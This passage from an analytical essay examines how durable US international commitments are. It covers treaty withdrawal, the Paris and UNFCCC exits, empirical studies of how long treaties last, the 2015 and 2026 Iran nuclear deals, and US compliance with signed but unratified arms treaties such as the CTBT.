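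Finding a suitable plaintiff would be harder. Federal courts require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury of their own. The House members who sued over the ABM Treaty failed partly because the injury they claimed was to Congress as an institution. The House or the Senate might do better if it formally authorized a lawsuit, since the president would have nullified its right to vote on withdrawal. An early Senate version of Section 1250A included a procedure for authorizing such suits, but negotiators for the two chambers dropped it. A company that benefits from NATO purchasing rules might also sue, if it could prove a specific loss.

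If a court did reach the main question, it would probably use the approach that Justice Robert Jackson set out in 1952. Under that approach, a president who defies a statute can win only if the Constitution gives the president exclusive power over the subject. The president met this demanding test in 2015, when the passport dispute returned to the Supreme Court and the Court struck down the statute because it interfered with the president's exclusive power to recognize foreign governments.

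The case for exclusive presidential power over treaty withdrawal looks weaker. Congress shared in these decisions for a century, and most later withdrawals show only that presidents may act when Congress has not objected. Section 1250A is therefore more likely to survive if a court rules on it than it is to get a ruling at all. Even if a court upheld it, the section would guarantee only formal NATO membership, because it does not oblige a president to defend an ally.

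### Climate: five reversals and a sixth under way

American climate policy can be used to compare different forms of commitment on the same subject. The US has declined to ratify one agreement, joined and left another twice, and is now leaving a treaty that the Senate approved.

In July 1997, while governments were negotiating what became the Kyoto Protocol, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. It urged the president not to sign any agreement that would limit developed countries' emissions without also setting commitments for developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution was not binding, and it left room for an agreement that met these conditions. But the protocol finished that December set emission limits only for developed countries, so it did not meet the first condition.

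The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate. George W. Bush announced in 2001 that he opposed it. Because the United States had not ratified the protocol, he did not need to withdraw the country from it.

Barack Obama avoided the same problem with the Paris Agreement by joining it on executive authority in 2016. Countries set their own emissions targets under the agreement, and the targets are not legally binding, which helped his administration argue that it did not need a new vote. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave. The agreement barred countries from giving notice of withdrawal in its first three years and required them to wait another year after giving notice. The withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the election Trump lost, according to dates from a UN spokesman published by 21st Century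 Chronicle.

According to ESG Today's *U.S. Formally Exits the Paris Agreement (Again)*, Biden signed an order to rejoin on his first day in office, and the country was back in the agreement 30 days later. Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 and gave notice again within a week. The three-year restriction had expired by then, so only the one-year wait applied. The United Nations' official notice, *United States of America* (2025), gives 27 January 2026 as the date of the second exit. No other country has left the agreement.

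These reversals fit the usual account of executive agreements as easy to make and easy to cancel.

In 1992, the Senate approved the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which President George H. W. Bush had submitted to it. The Paris Agreement later grew out of this convention. The United States was the first industrialized country to ratify the convention, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*, and every country eventually signed it. The convention creates a system for reporting emissions and negotiating further agreements but does not set binding limits on emissions.

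In February 2025 Trump ordered Secretary of State Marco Rubio to look for treaties and organizations contrary to American interests, Scientific American reported. On 7 January 2026 Trump signed a memorandum directing the country to leave 66 of them. The World Resources Institute's statement *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026) confirms that the climate convention was on the list. Formal notice followed on 27 February.

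The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) gives 27 February 2027 as the date of US withdrawal from the convention. As of early December 2026, the United States is outside the Paris Agreement and still a party to the convention, but it has largely stopped taking part. An 18-member House delegation attended the November 2026 climate summit in Turkey, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026), but the administration sent nobody for the second year running.

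The US move to leave the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change weakens the claim that Senate approval secures a commitment. The Senate had approved the convention, unlike the Paris Agreement, which was never submitted to it, and the convention had been American law for more than thirty years. Yet the president needed only a memorandum and a letter to begin withdrawing. The two agreements have nearly identical withdrawal clauses, so approval by two-thirds of the Senate gave the convention no more legal protection than Obama's decision gave Paris.

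Senate approval may have given the UN climate convention some political protection. George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol and Donald Trump left the Paris Agreement in his first term, but both kept the country in the convention. The convention's modest demands could explain this just as well, since they give a president little reason to leave.

This withdrawal may also be harder to undo than the earlier ones. Gelles and Friedman (2026), in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*, report that some people already hope for an American return if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028. But only parties to the convention can join the Paris Agreement, so a new president would first have to rejoin the convention, and it is unsettled whether the Senate's 1992 consent would still be enough. If it is not, rejoining would require a new two-thirds Senate vote, even though a president could withdraw without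 the Senate.

### Would a statute be more reliable?

Senate approval may not stop a president from leaving a treaty, but Hathaway argues that an agreement approved by both houses offers more security, provided Congress votes on the finished text. One reason is that the law approving the agreement can also make the necessary changes to domestic law, whereas a treaty often needs a separate statute.

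Hathaway's other reason is that Congress has a stronger claim to control withdrawal from congressional-executive agreements, because it approves them under its ordinary power to pass laws. The law is unsettled, however. The law professor John Setear maintains that a president can withdraw from such an agreement unilaterally, just as with a treaty.

Hathaway's position is closer to Setear's than this contrast suggests. She accepts that a president, acting alone, may withdraw from either kind of agreement unless Congress has expressly limited that power. The Senate can add such a limit to its resolution on a treaty, and both houses can add one to a statute approving an agreement. The main difference is that the president cannot cancel the statute, so any rules it creates that can operate without the international agreement survive.

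How much federal law protects a commitment after a president withdraws from an agreement depends on what the United States has promised. A tariff cut written into law could continue to help foreign exporters after withdrawal from the underlying trade agreement, unless Congress had tied the two together. A weapons limit would gain much less, because the other side mainly wants to know what the president will do with the weapons. Congress would have to write the limit itself into law to provide similar protection.

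### Do treaties last longer?

Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, tested the question with data and reached a conclusion less favourable to Hathaway. He examined 7,966 international agreements that the United States made between 1982 and 2012 and tracked how long each one lasted using *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's regular list of current agreements. He counted an agreement as having ended if it appeared in one edition but not the next.

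Nyarko used survival analysis, a method borrowed from medicine. Researchers use it to estimate how likely patients are to live for a given time after treatment, even though some are still alive when the study ends. Nyarko could therefore include agreements that were still in force in 2012 without knowing when they would end. He compared treaties with executive agreements, adjusting for subject, partner country, president and whether the opposing party held power in Congress.

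Treaties had a higher estimated chance of survival than comparable congressional-executive agreements. In an earlier draft, Nyarko attributes the difference to the political effort needed to win Senate approval. A president willing to make that effort shows other governments that the promise is serious. He concludes that abolishing the treaty as a form of agreement would remove a useful way for presidents to show how committed they are.

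In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) objects that Nyarko did not account for how long the parties meant each agreement to last. Many executive agreements are supposed to expire. For example, the United States and Taiwan made four agreements on American farm exports between 1957 and 1967, adjusting the goods and quantities as conditions changed. Nyarko's method would treat the end of each such agreement as a failure even though the cooperation continued.

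Koremenos supports this objection with 76 American agreements from a random sample of those registered with the United Nations. Executive agreements in the sample were much more likely than treaties to deal with unpredictable conditions, such as changing commodity prices, and to have a fixed term. A fixed term can make a promise more credible, because each government has to keep the promise only while it still suits the circumstances. Koremenos also notes that some permanent treaties last because they require very little, which may be true of the climate convention.

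The same problem can affect treaties. START I, for example, expired in December 2009 after running its full term. *Treaties in Force* then dropped it, as it would have dropped a treaty that a president had abandoned. Koremenos's objection is strong, but her sample is small and she does not rerun Nyarko's analysis with intended duration included. Some of the difference he found could remain.

There is also a selection problem, because presidents do not choose an agreement's form at random. They may use treaties for agreements that already have support in both parties and that they expect to last. If so, these agreements would have lasted longer in any form. Adjusting for subject and president only partly corrects for this, because two tax or defence agreements made by the same president can have very different prospects.

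The result is useful to a foreign government even if selection explains it. If presidents seek 67 votes only for promises they expect to endure, a foreign government can infer that expectation from the choice of a treaty, even if the treaty form does nothing to protect the promise later. But the result would then give no reason to think that putting a weakly supported agreement through the Senate would make it last.

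Nyarko's findings also do not refute Hathaway, because agreements that Congress approved after negotiation are too rare to affect his comparison much. But Nyarko cites an earlier study by Koremenos that challenges Hathaway's claim about withdrawal more directly. Koremenos found that about 70% of international agreements contain a withdrawal clause, which a president can use whatever form the agreement takes.

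## How Iran bargained over a promise the next president could cancel

Since 2015 Iran has made two major deals with American presidents covering its nuclear programme, and the Senate voted on neither as a treaty. Barack Obama made the first, and Donald Trump cancelled it after Iran had carried out its early steps. Trump made the second during a war and withdrew the last of its concessions within a month. Between the two deals, Iranian negotiators spent more than a year asking Joe Biden to guarantee that no later president would leave the first. They did not get one, and in 2026 they asked for benefits in advance.

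### The 2015 deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran would limit its nuclear programme, and the others would lift sanctions. The parties described these steps in the text as voluntary measures, and none of them signed it. The State Department later told Congress that the plan was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, which made it nonbinding.

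When a congressman asked that month why the deal was not a treaty, Secretary of State John Kerry answered that "you can't pass a treaty anymore." This one would have failed, since none of the Senate's 54 Republicans supported it. The nonbinding form also suited the administration, which wanted to be able to restore sanctions quickly if Iran cheated.

Iran had to act before it got sanctions relief. According to Just Security's *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU*, Iran shipped out 98% of its enriched uranium and poured concrete into the core of its only reactor capable of producing weapons-grade plutonium. It also put about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, into storage. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, verified these steps in January 2016. The United States and the European Union then suspended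 their nuclear-related "secondary" sanctions, which penalize foreign companies for doing business with Iran.

The American steps were easier to reverse. Obama waived sanctions laws but did not repeal them, and the deal did not require an administration to ask Congress for repeal until 2023. Until then, a president could restore the sanctions by ending the waivers.

Iran did get two protections. The deal stated that Iran would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its own commitments, and the UN Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231. The resolution also protected the other side, because if a participant complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

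### The letter from 47 senators

Iran had warning of the risk. In March 2015, four months before the deal, Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas and 46 other Republicans published an open letter to Iran's leaders. They wrote that they would regard any agreement Congress had not approved as a mere executive agreement between Obama and Iran's supreme leader. The next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen", they said, and future Congresses could change its terms. They added that Obama would leave office in January 2017, while many senators would stay for years.

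Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, dismissed the letter as propaganda with no legal value. He said that a change of government does not release a country from its international obligations, so a president who revoked the agreement would violate international law. He added that Congress could not rewrite the deal because several other powers were parties to it and the Security Council would endorse it.

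Two days after the letter, Kerry told senators that the administration was not negotiating a legally binding plan. His statement answered the claim that Congress could modify the agreement, but it also weakened Zarif's argument, which assumed a legal obligation. The senators turned out to be right that a later president could cancel the agreement. Zarif correctly predicted that leaving would put Washington at odds with its partners, but he overestimated how much their support would help Iran.

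### How the review act let the deal proceed

Many members of Congress resented their exclusion from the talks. In May 2015 Congress passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act (INARA) by 98 to 1 in the Senate and 400 to 25 in the House. It requires the president to send Congress any agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, binding or not, within five days of reaching it. Congress then has 30 days to review the agreement, although the act allowed 60 in the summer of 2015. During the review, the president may not relax statutory sanctions.

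Under the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, Congress can block the sanctions relief only by passing a joint resolution of disapproval. The president can veto that resolution, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A deal can therefore survive with the support of only 34 senators, whereas a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

In September 2015, 58 senators, including four Democrats, voted to end debate on a resolution disapproving the deal, two short of the 60 needed. Obama therefore did not need to use his veto, and the deal went ahead with the support of 42 senators, fewer than had voted for the test ban treaty.

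In *Uncertifiable and Illegal, but Probably Unstoppable*, a critical analysis of the later memorandum, Misztal (2026) plausibly argues that the 2015 review helped prepare the ground for Trump's withdrawal by showing that a bipartisan majority found the deal inadequate. The vote also showed Iran that the deal depended heavily on who won the next presidential election.

### The American exit

Trump kept the deal for more than fifteen months. INARA required him to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying and that the sanctions relief was justified. He did so twice in 2017 and then refused in October. His refusal gave Congress a fast procedure for restoring sanctions, which it did not use. On 8 May 2018 Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and began restoring the sanctions himself.

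Trump complained that the deal's main limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. He also cited documents that Israeli agents had taken from Tehran, which described past weapons research.

Inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to the deal. Twice in 2016, Iran slightly exceeded a limit on heavy water, a material used in some reactors, and it corrected this each time. The day after Trump's announcement, the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, said that Iran was implementing its nuclear commitments. His inspectors checked only what the deal covered, so their findings are not evidence against Trump's complaints about what it left out.

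The other parties stayed in the deal but could not replace what Iran lost. Secondary sanctions forced foreign companies to choose between Iran and the American market, and most chose the American market. The French company Total, for example, abandoned a large gas project. European governments set up a special trading channel, which did almost no business.

Iran kept to the limits for about a year after the American exit and then began to exceed them in stages. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, far above the deal's limit of 3.67% but below the roughly 90% usually needed for weapons.

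### The search for a guarantee

Indirect talks on reviving the deal opened in Vienna in April 2021. Iran wanted an assurance that no later president would withdraw again. American officials replied that Biden could not legally bind a successor. Biden could only state his own intentions. In October 2021 he joined the leaders of Britain, France and Germany in a statement welcoming his commitment to stay in the deal as long as Iran complied.

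Making the deal a treaty would not have stopped the next president from cancelling it, since presidents can withdraw from treaties too, and Congress was never likely to pass a statute limiting withdrawal. In March 2022, 49 of the 50 Republican senators said they would not support the agreement then being negotiated.

The negotiators therefore discussed several substitutes:

- **A statement from Congress.** Iran's foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, suggested in February 2022 that Congress or its leaders could declare political support for the deal.
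- **Protection for companies.** According to press reports, foreign firms might have had about two and a half years to continue their contracts in Iran if the United States left again.
- **A test of sanctions relief.** Iran wanted time to check that it could really sell oil and receive payment before it completed its own steps.
- **Stored centrifuges.** Iran wanted to keep its advanced machines at home under IAEA seal, so that it could restart them if Washington withdrew.

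The statement from Congress and the protection for companies both relied on American politicians to honour another promise. A new president could override the statement and could probably also have ended the protection. Iran, however, could use the stored centrifuges without anyone's permission. They would have given the United States a stronger reason to stay in the agreement, though it could still have left.

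The talks stalled in the autumn of 2022, partly over an IAEA investigation into uranium traces at undeclared Iranian sites, so the lack of a guarantee was only one reason they failed.

### The memorandum of June 2026

By 2026 Iran had to fear American military attack as well as sanctions. Just Security notes that American and Israeli forces had attacked Iran twice in a year while negotiations were under way. The second attack, on 28 February 2026, began a war in which Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire on 8 April.

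On 17 June, Trump signed a 14-paragraph memorandum of understanding at Versailles, and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed it in Tehran. Naharnet's *Full text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026) gives a transcript of an American official reading it to reporters. Under paragraph 13, talks on a final deal would start only after both sides had begun to carry out five of the paragraphs, four of which contained American commitments. The nuclear questions came later. Under the 2015 deal, by contrast, Iran completed its main nuclear steps before it received sanctions relief.

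| Commitment | Who | When due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| End military operations | Both | On signing | Fighting resumed by the end of June |
| Lift the naval blockade | US | Start on signing, finish within 30 days | Trump reimposed it in mid-July |
| Arrange free passage through the strait | Iran | On signing, for 60 days | Iran announced a new closure in July |
| Allow Iranian oil sales | US | On signing | Licence issued 22 June, revoked 7 July |
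| Release frozen Iranian funds | US | On implementation, by a procedure still to be agreed | Still under negotiation on 1 July |
| Settle enriched uranium, sanctions and a $300 billion reconstruction plan | Both | In a final deal, within 60 days | No final deal |

Until a final deal, Iran would keep its nuclear programme as it was, and the United States would impose no new sanctions and send no additional forces. A binding Security Council resolution would endorse the final deal.

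In *Five Key Legal Questions*, published by the International Law and Security Forum, former State Department lawyer Orde Kittrie concludes that the memorandum's text alone does not settle whether it was binding. He notes that both presidents signed it and that it uses words such as "undertake" and "agree", which usually signal a binding agreement. But it has none of the usual clauses on entry into force, amendment or termination.

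He also argues that Trump promised more than a president can deliver. The memorandum said the United States would end all its sanctions under the final deal, including those on missiles and human rights. Congress wrote some of these into law, so a president might be able to waive them but could not repeal them.

### Did the oil licence break the law?

Trump said of the agreement, "Send it to Congress, please," and the White House submitted it on 18 June. INARA bars relief from statutory sanctions for 30 days after the president submits an agreement, in this case until about 18 July. On 22 June the Treasury issued a licence that allowed Iran to sell oil.

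The administration evidently believed some or all of INARA did not apply. It reportedly relied on an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which it had not published or shared with Congress when Kittrie wrote. In Small Wars Journal's *Why Hasn’t the Trump Administration Complied with the Law* (2026), Kittrie and Duncan Hollis list other apparent failures. The administration had not sent the required assessment of how it would verify Iran's compliance, or the president's certification that the agreement served American security. It also had not sent any side agreements, although Vice President JD Vance had said some existed.

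On the published evidence, the licence probably breached INARA. The act covers any agreement "related to the nuclear program of Iran", whatever its form, and two of the memorandum's paragraphs deal with that programme. Misztal opposed the memorandum and Just Security's article supported it, but both read the act this way. The article urged Congress to repeal INARA so that the relief could go ahead lawfully. The unpublished opinion may contain a better argument for the licence's legality, but the act's wording makes that unlikely.

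Iran depended on this disputed step for its oil relief because the licence lasted from 22 June to 7 July, entirely within the period when INARA barred such relief. If Trump had followed the act as its critics read it, the memorandum would have collapsed before Iran received any relief from the statutory oil sanctions.

### The collapse and what followed

The two governments met in Switzerland on 21 and 22 June and agreed to set up working groups, but they soon disagreed in public about whether inspectors would return. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the ceasefire broke down about two weeks after the deal was announced, when the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated. Negotiators still met in Doha at the end of June and agreed on a channel for recording violations, according to the South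 China Morning Post's *Trump sees progress as US and Iran hold talks in Qatar* (2026).

On 7 July the administration revoked the oil licence after what CBS News' *U.S. rescinds waiver permitting Iranian oil sales after Iran attacks tankers* describes as Iranian attacks on three tankers. On 13 July Trump announced that he would restore the blockade, which removed the last American concession 26 days after the signing, according to ABC News' *Trump's Strait of Hormuz blockade erases the last concession to Iran* (2026). The 60 days for reaching a final deal ran out on 17 August.

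In September Iran proposed to reopen the strait and resume nuclear talks within a week if the United States lifted the blockade, allowed oil sales and restored a regional ceasefire. Trump rejected the proposal, Ravid (2026) reported in *Trump says he rejected the latest Iranian proposal*. The administration thought economic pressure would produce better terms, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump rejects Iran’s seven-day ceasefire plan*.

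Another round of indirect talks, mediated by Qatar, ended on 2 November without a breakthrough. Iran offered to compress its plan into two days but would not change the order. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Qatari mediated US-Iran talks end with no breakthrough towards deal*, Iran insisted on verifying that the United States had met all its conditions before nuclear talks could resume.

Iran still held roughly that position in early December. Abbas Araghchi, the foreign minister, called the June memorandum an "available basis" for negotiations, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). In an interview reported the next day in Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026), he said Iran did not trust the United States. He wanted it either to meet seven Iranian demands or to take confidence-building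 steps before technical talks.

### Which tactics worked

International endorsement helped Iran least. Resolution 2231 did not stop Trump from leaving the 2015 deal or lead companies to ignore American sanctions. It did give other governments a reason to resist him in 2020, when he tried to use it to restore UN sanctions. Most Security Council members replied that the United States had given up that right by leaving the deal. But Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, used the same procedure in September 2025 to restore the sanctions over Iran's own breaches. The 2026 memorandum promised a new resolution only after a final deal, so Iran never received that protection.

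In 2026, Iran limited its risk by offering free passage for only 60 days and a nuclear freeze only until a final deal. But 60 days left very little time to settle decades-old disputes, and each side had reason to save its main concessions for the end. Expiry dates had also hurt the 2015 deal by giving Trump one of his main arguments for leaving.

Getting benefits early worked for Iran on a small scale. Iran sold oil under the June licence, reportedly gaining billions of dollars in relief, without first having to accept new nuclear limits. But the licence lasted 15 days. In 2016, Iran received relief only after completing its nuclear steps, and then kept it for more than two years. The order of steps mattered less than how long Washington wanted the deal to continue. Early relief also made the memorandum harder to defend in the United States, where, Davenport reports, members of both parties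 criticized it as a win for Iran.

Reversible concessions protected Iran better. It had stored centrifuges and kept its expertise, so it could rebuild its nuclear programme after 2018 and regain bargaining power. But the prospect of Iran rebuilding did not keep Trump in the deal, and the rebuilt programme became one of the stated reasons for attacking Iran.

Iran got its best terms because it controlled the strait. Officials told ABC News that many of Trump's advisers doubted Iran would keep its word, but that he wanted to relieve the economic damage from the closure. Iran's control of the strait then helped to destroy the agreement, because the administration, according to the officials, lost interest in preserving the memorandum once it became clear that Iran would not give up that control. The United States had kept leverage too, since it could restore sanctions and a blockade within days.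 Each government could immediately punish the other for a suspected breach, but they had no agreed way to settle who had broken the deal first.

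## Whether the record shows institutional constraint or bad faith

American officials told Iran that Biden could not bind his successor, and Clinton blamed Senate Republicans for the defeat of the test ban treaty. People who accept such explanations think American presidents mostly mean what they promise but cannot always deliver it. Sceptics think the United States wants commitments from other countries without binding itself, and uses the Senate as an excuse.

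A government acts in bad faith if it signs an agreement it does not intend to join, blames its legislature when it is itself unwilling to join, or breaks a promise because keeping it has become inconvenient. This definition is narrow so that it excludes open refusals, which break no promise.

| | Institutional constraint predicts | Bad faith predicts |
|---|---|---|
| After signature | Presidents try to win approval | Presidents sign with no plan to join |
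| If approval does not come | The country mostly keeps to what it signed | The country breaks the agreement when that is convenient |
| What decides the outcome | The number of votes in the Senate | The president's wishes, with the Senate as an excuse |

The most useful evidence is what the United States did after signing an agreement that the Senate had not approved, because the lack of approval gave it an excuse to do as it liked. Compliance is stronger evidence of good faith when it required some sacrifice, since a country may keep a promise only because doing so is easy.

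### What a signature requires

Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is the main rule on signed but unratified treaties. It requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose until it has made clear that it does not intend to join. The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 and has never ratified it, but the State Department regards many of its rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined.

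The duty requires much less than compliance with the whole treaty. If two countries sign an agreement to return a captured ship, for example, the holder may keep it in port until ratification but may not sink it. Article 18 sets no time limit for signatories, so the duty can last for decades. Lawyers often disagree about what it forbids, because few treaties have a purpose that a single act could defeat.

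The test ban treaty is an unusually clear case because its whole purpose is to prevent nuclear tests. In September 2016 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, declared that a test would "defeat the object or purpose of the treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026). A few weeks after the Senate rejected the treaty, two former arms control lawyers, Bunn and Rhinelander, argued in *Senate CTBT Rejection Not The End* (1999) that the vote had not ended the United States' duty not to defeat that purpose.

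Helms, who had insisted on the vote partly to end the duty, did not end the treaty's chances of ratification either. He commissioned a study of treaty law from the Congressional Research Service, which concluded that the Senate could still reconsider a treaty it had rejected (Nagan and Slemmens 2010, *National Security Policy and Ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*).

### Two arms agreements kept without ratification

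Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons from March 1976. Gerald Ford sent it to the Senate in July 1976, and both governments said they would respect the limit in the meantime. Jimmy Carter preferred to negotiate a complete ban, and Ronald Reagan wanted stronger verification, partly because his administration suspected that some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a new verification protocol in June 1990, and the Senate approved the treaty that September, 98 to 0.

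The United States therefore observed the limit for fourteen years before it ratified the treaty. This was something of a burden, because many American warheads had yields above 150 kilotons and engineers could no longer test them at full power. But the Senate caused little of the delay. Two presidents in a row wanted a different agreement, and once a president pressed for this one, no senator voted against it.

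SALT II is a harder test because the president who inherited it had opposed it. Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty in June 1979, and Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Reagan campaigned against the treaty in 1980 and never sought approval for it, but he announced in 1982 that the United States would not undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In 1985 he ordered the navy to dismantle a missile submarine so that a new one would not put the country over one of the treaty's limits.

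In May 1986 Reagan cited Soviet violations and said that the SALT limits would no longer guide American decisions. That November the air force exceeded one of those limits by equipping another bomber with cruise missiles. The treaty would have expired at the end of 1985, so the United States had kept to the limits for almost a year longer than ratification would have required.

Reagan also had a practical reason for restraint, because many officials expected the Soviet Union to add missiles faster than the United States if the limits ended. Still, dismantling a working submarine to comply with an unratified treaty is hard to reconcile with a habit of breaking promises when convenient.

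Presidents have sometimes won Senate approval very late because they waited until they had the votes. Bunn and Rhinelander cite the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of gas and germ weapons. The Senate did not approve it until the mid-1970s. Lyndon Johnson likewise did not push for a vote on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, when Nixon opposed it as a candidate. Nixon changed his mind in office and won the vote in 1969.

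How many Senate votes a treaty can win depends partly on the president's party. Bunn and Rhinelander knew of only one important security treaty since the 1940s that a Democratic administration had negotiated and the Senate had approved, the 1963 partial test ban. It lacked two-thirds support until the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, endorsed it two days before the vote. The Senate has since approved a second, New START. The Chemical Weapons Convention came to the Senate under Clinton, but the Reagan and Bush administrations had negotiated it, which helped Clinton win Republican votes. This pattern is consistent with institutional constraint, but it also means that a treaty's merits and a president's sincerity may matter less than which party negotiated it.

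### Nuclear testing since 1992

Congress imposed a moratorium on American nuclear tests in 1992. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), the law also prohibited underground tests after September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, which lifted the prohibition. Since then, the US signature on the test ban treaty has been the main legal barrier to an American underground test of 150 kilotons or less.

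| President | On ratification | On testing |
|---|---|---|
| George H. W. Bush | No treaty yet | Signed the moratorium law; last US test in September 1992 |
| Clinton | Signed the treaty and lost the vote | Extended the moratorium |
| George W. Bush | Opposed | Kept the moratorium |
| Obama | Promised to pursue it; no vote | Kept the moratorium |
| Trump, first term | Declined to seek it | Kept the moratorium, but officials discussed a test |
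| Biden | In favour; no vote | Kept the moratorium |
| Trump, second term | Not pursuing it | Ordered testing "on an equal basis" |

George W. Bush's record is the most informative. His administration restated its opposition to ratification in 2001, 2002 and 2007, according to Nagan and Slemmens. The defence official who restated it in 2002 also said that the administration would continue to observe the moratorium. Bush did not withdraw the American signature, though he did withdraw it from another treaty.

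Obama's record fits both readings to some extent. In Prague in April 2009 he promised to pursue ratification of the test ban treaty "immediately and aggressively", but he never brought it to a vote. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* attributes this to a lack of Senate support and to the effort New START required. This is convincing, since even New START cleared the two-thirds requirement by only six votes. There is little reason to think Obama's promise was insincere, though it was rash.

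The United States has given up little by observing the nuclear testing moratorium, which weakens the moratorium as evidence of good faith. The United States had carried out 1,054 tests by 1992, while China had carried out 45 when it stopped in 1996. The Congressional Research Service cites Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, who argued in 2025 that new American tests would let Russia and China resume their own and catch up. In 2024, the head of the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons saw "no technical reasons" to test.

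Clinton had made a similar calculation in July 1993. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), he saw some safety and reliability benefits in further nuclear tests but decided that the damage to American nonproliferation efforts would be greater.

In 2020 officials in the first Trump administration discussed conducting a nuclear test. According to press reports, some thought it would give Washington leverage in arms talks with Russia and China. A test for that purpose would have been close to a textbook case of bad faith, because the United States would have broken its duty as a signatory in order to gain a bargaining advantage. The administration did not conduct the test.

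### The order to test and the accusation against China

On 29 October 2025 Trump wrote that he had instructed the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports that his officials gave different explanations. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, defended "resuming testing". Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said the tests under discussion concerned the other parts of a weapon and involved no nuclear explosion. The treaty allows such tests.

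The United States had not resumed explosive nuclear testing by 24 September 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. This offers only limited reassurance, because the government aims to be able to test within 24 to 36 months of a president's decision. Even a serious order in October 2025 might not have produced an explosion by then.

In 2012 the United States co-sponsored a UN resolution urging countries to join the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), and only North Korea voted against it, according to the Arms Control Association's *UNGA Overwhelmingly Approves CTBT Resolution* (2012). But in 2025, when 168 countries voted for a similar resolution in a General Assembly committee, the United States alone voted against it, according to IPS's *US Stands Alone Defying UN Vote on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2025).

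*Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) reports that American diplomats said the country "is not currently pursuing CTBT ratification". This wording does not rule out joining later, and Article 18 releases a signatory only when it makes clear that it does not intend to join. *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* (Kimball, 2025) therefore treats the United States as still bound to respect the treaty's central purpose.

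On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament that Trump's phrase "an equal basis" had referred to secret Russian and Chinese tests. In the speech, published in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (DiNanno, 2026), he accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden its tests by "decoupling", or muffling them in a large underground cavity.

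*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States directly accused China for the first time of violating its obligations as a signatory of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Like the United States, China has signed the treaty but not ratified it, so the accusation held China to a duty with the same legal basis as America's own.

The public evidence is inconclusive. The treaty organization's monitoring network recorded two very small seismic events that day, twelve seconds apart. Both were far below the equivalent of 500 tons of TNT, roughly the smallest nuclear test the network is designed to detect. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a small signal from the area but could not confirm or rule out a test, since a natural earthquake can look similar. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for American testing.

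An on-site inspection might have settled the matter, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. The Senate's decision in 1999 therefore helped deny the United States a way to prove its own accusation, as did China's failure to ratify. The two governments have since looked for other methods. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment that used conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognize decoupled tests. The two countries have also discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites, an idea China reportedly raised first (CNA, *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites*, 2026).

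If the accusation is right, an American test would be a response to another country's violation, but if it is wrong, the accusation would look much more like the pretext for testing China describes. Either way, a test with any nuclear yield would contradict the 2016 declaration unless the United States first announced that it no longer intended to join the treaty.

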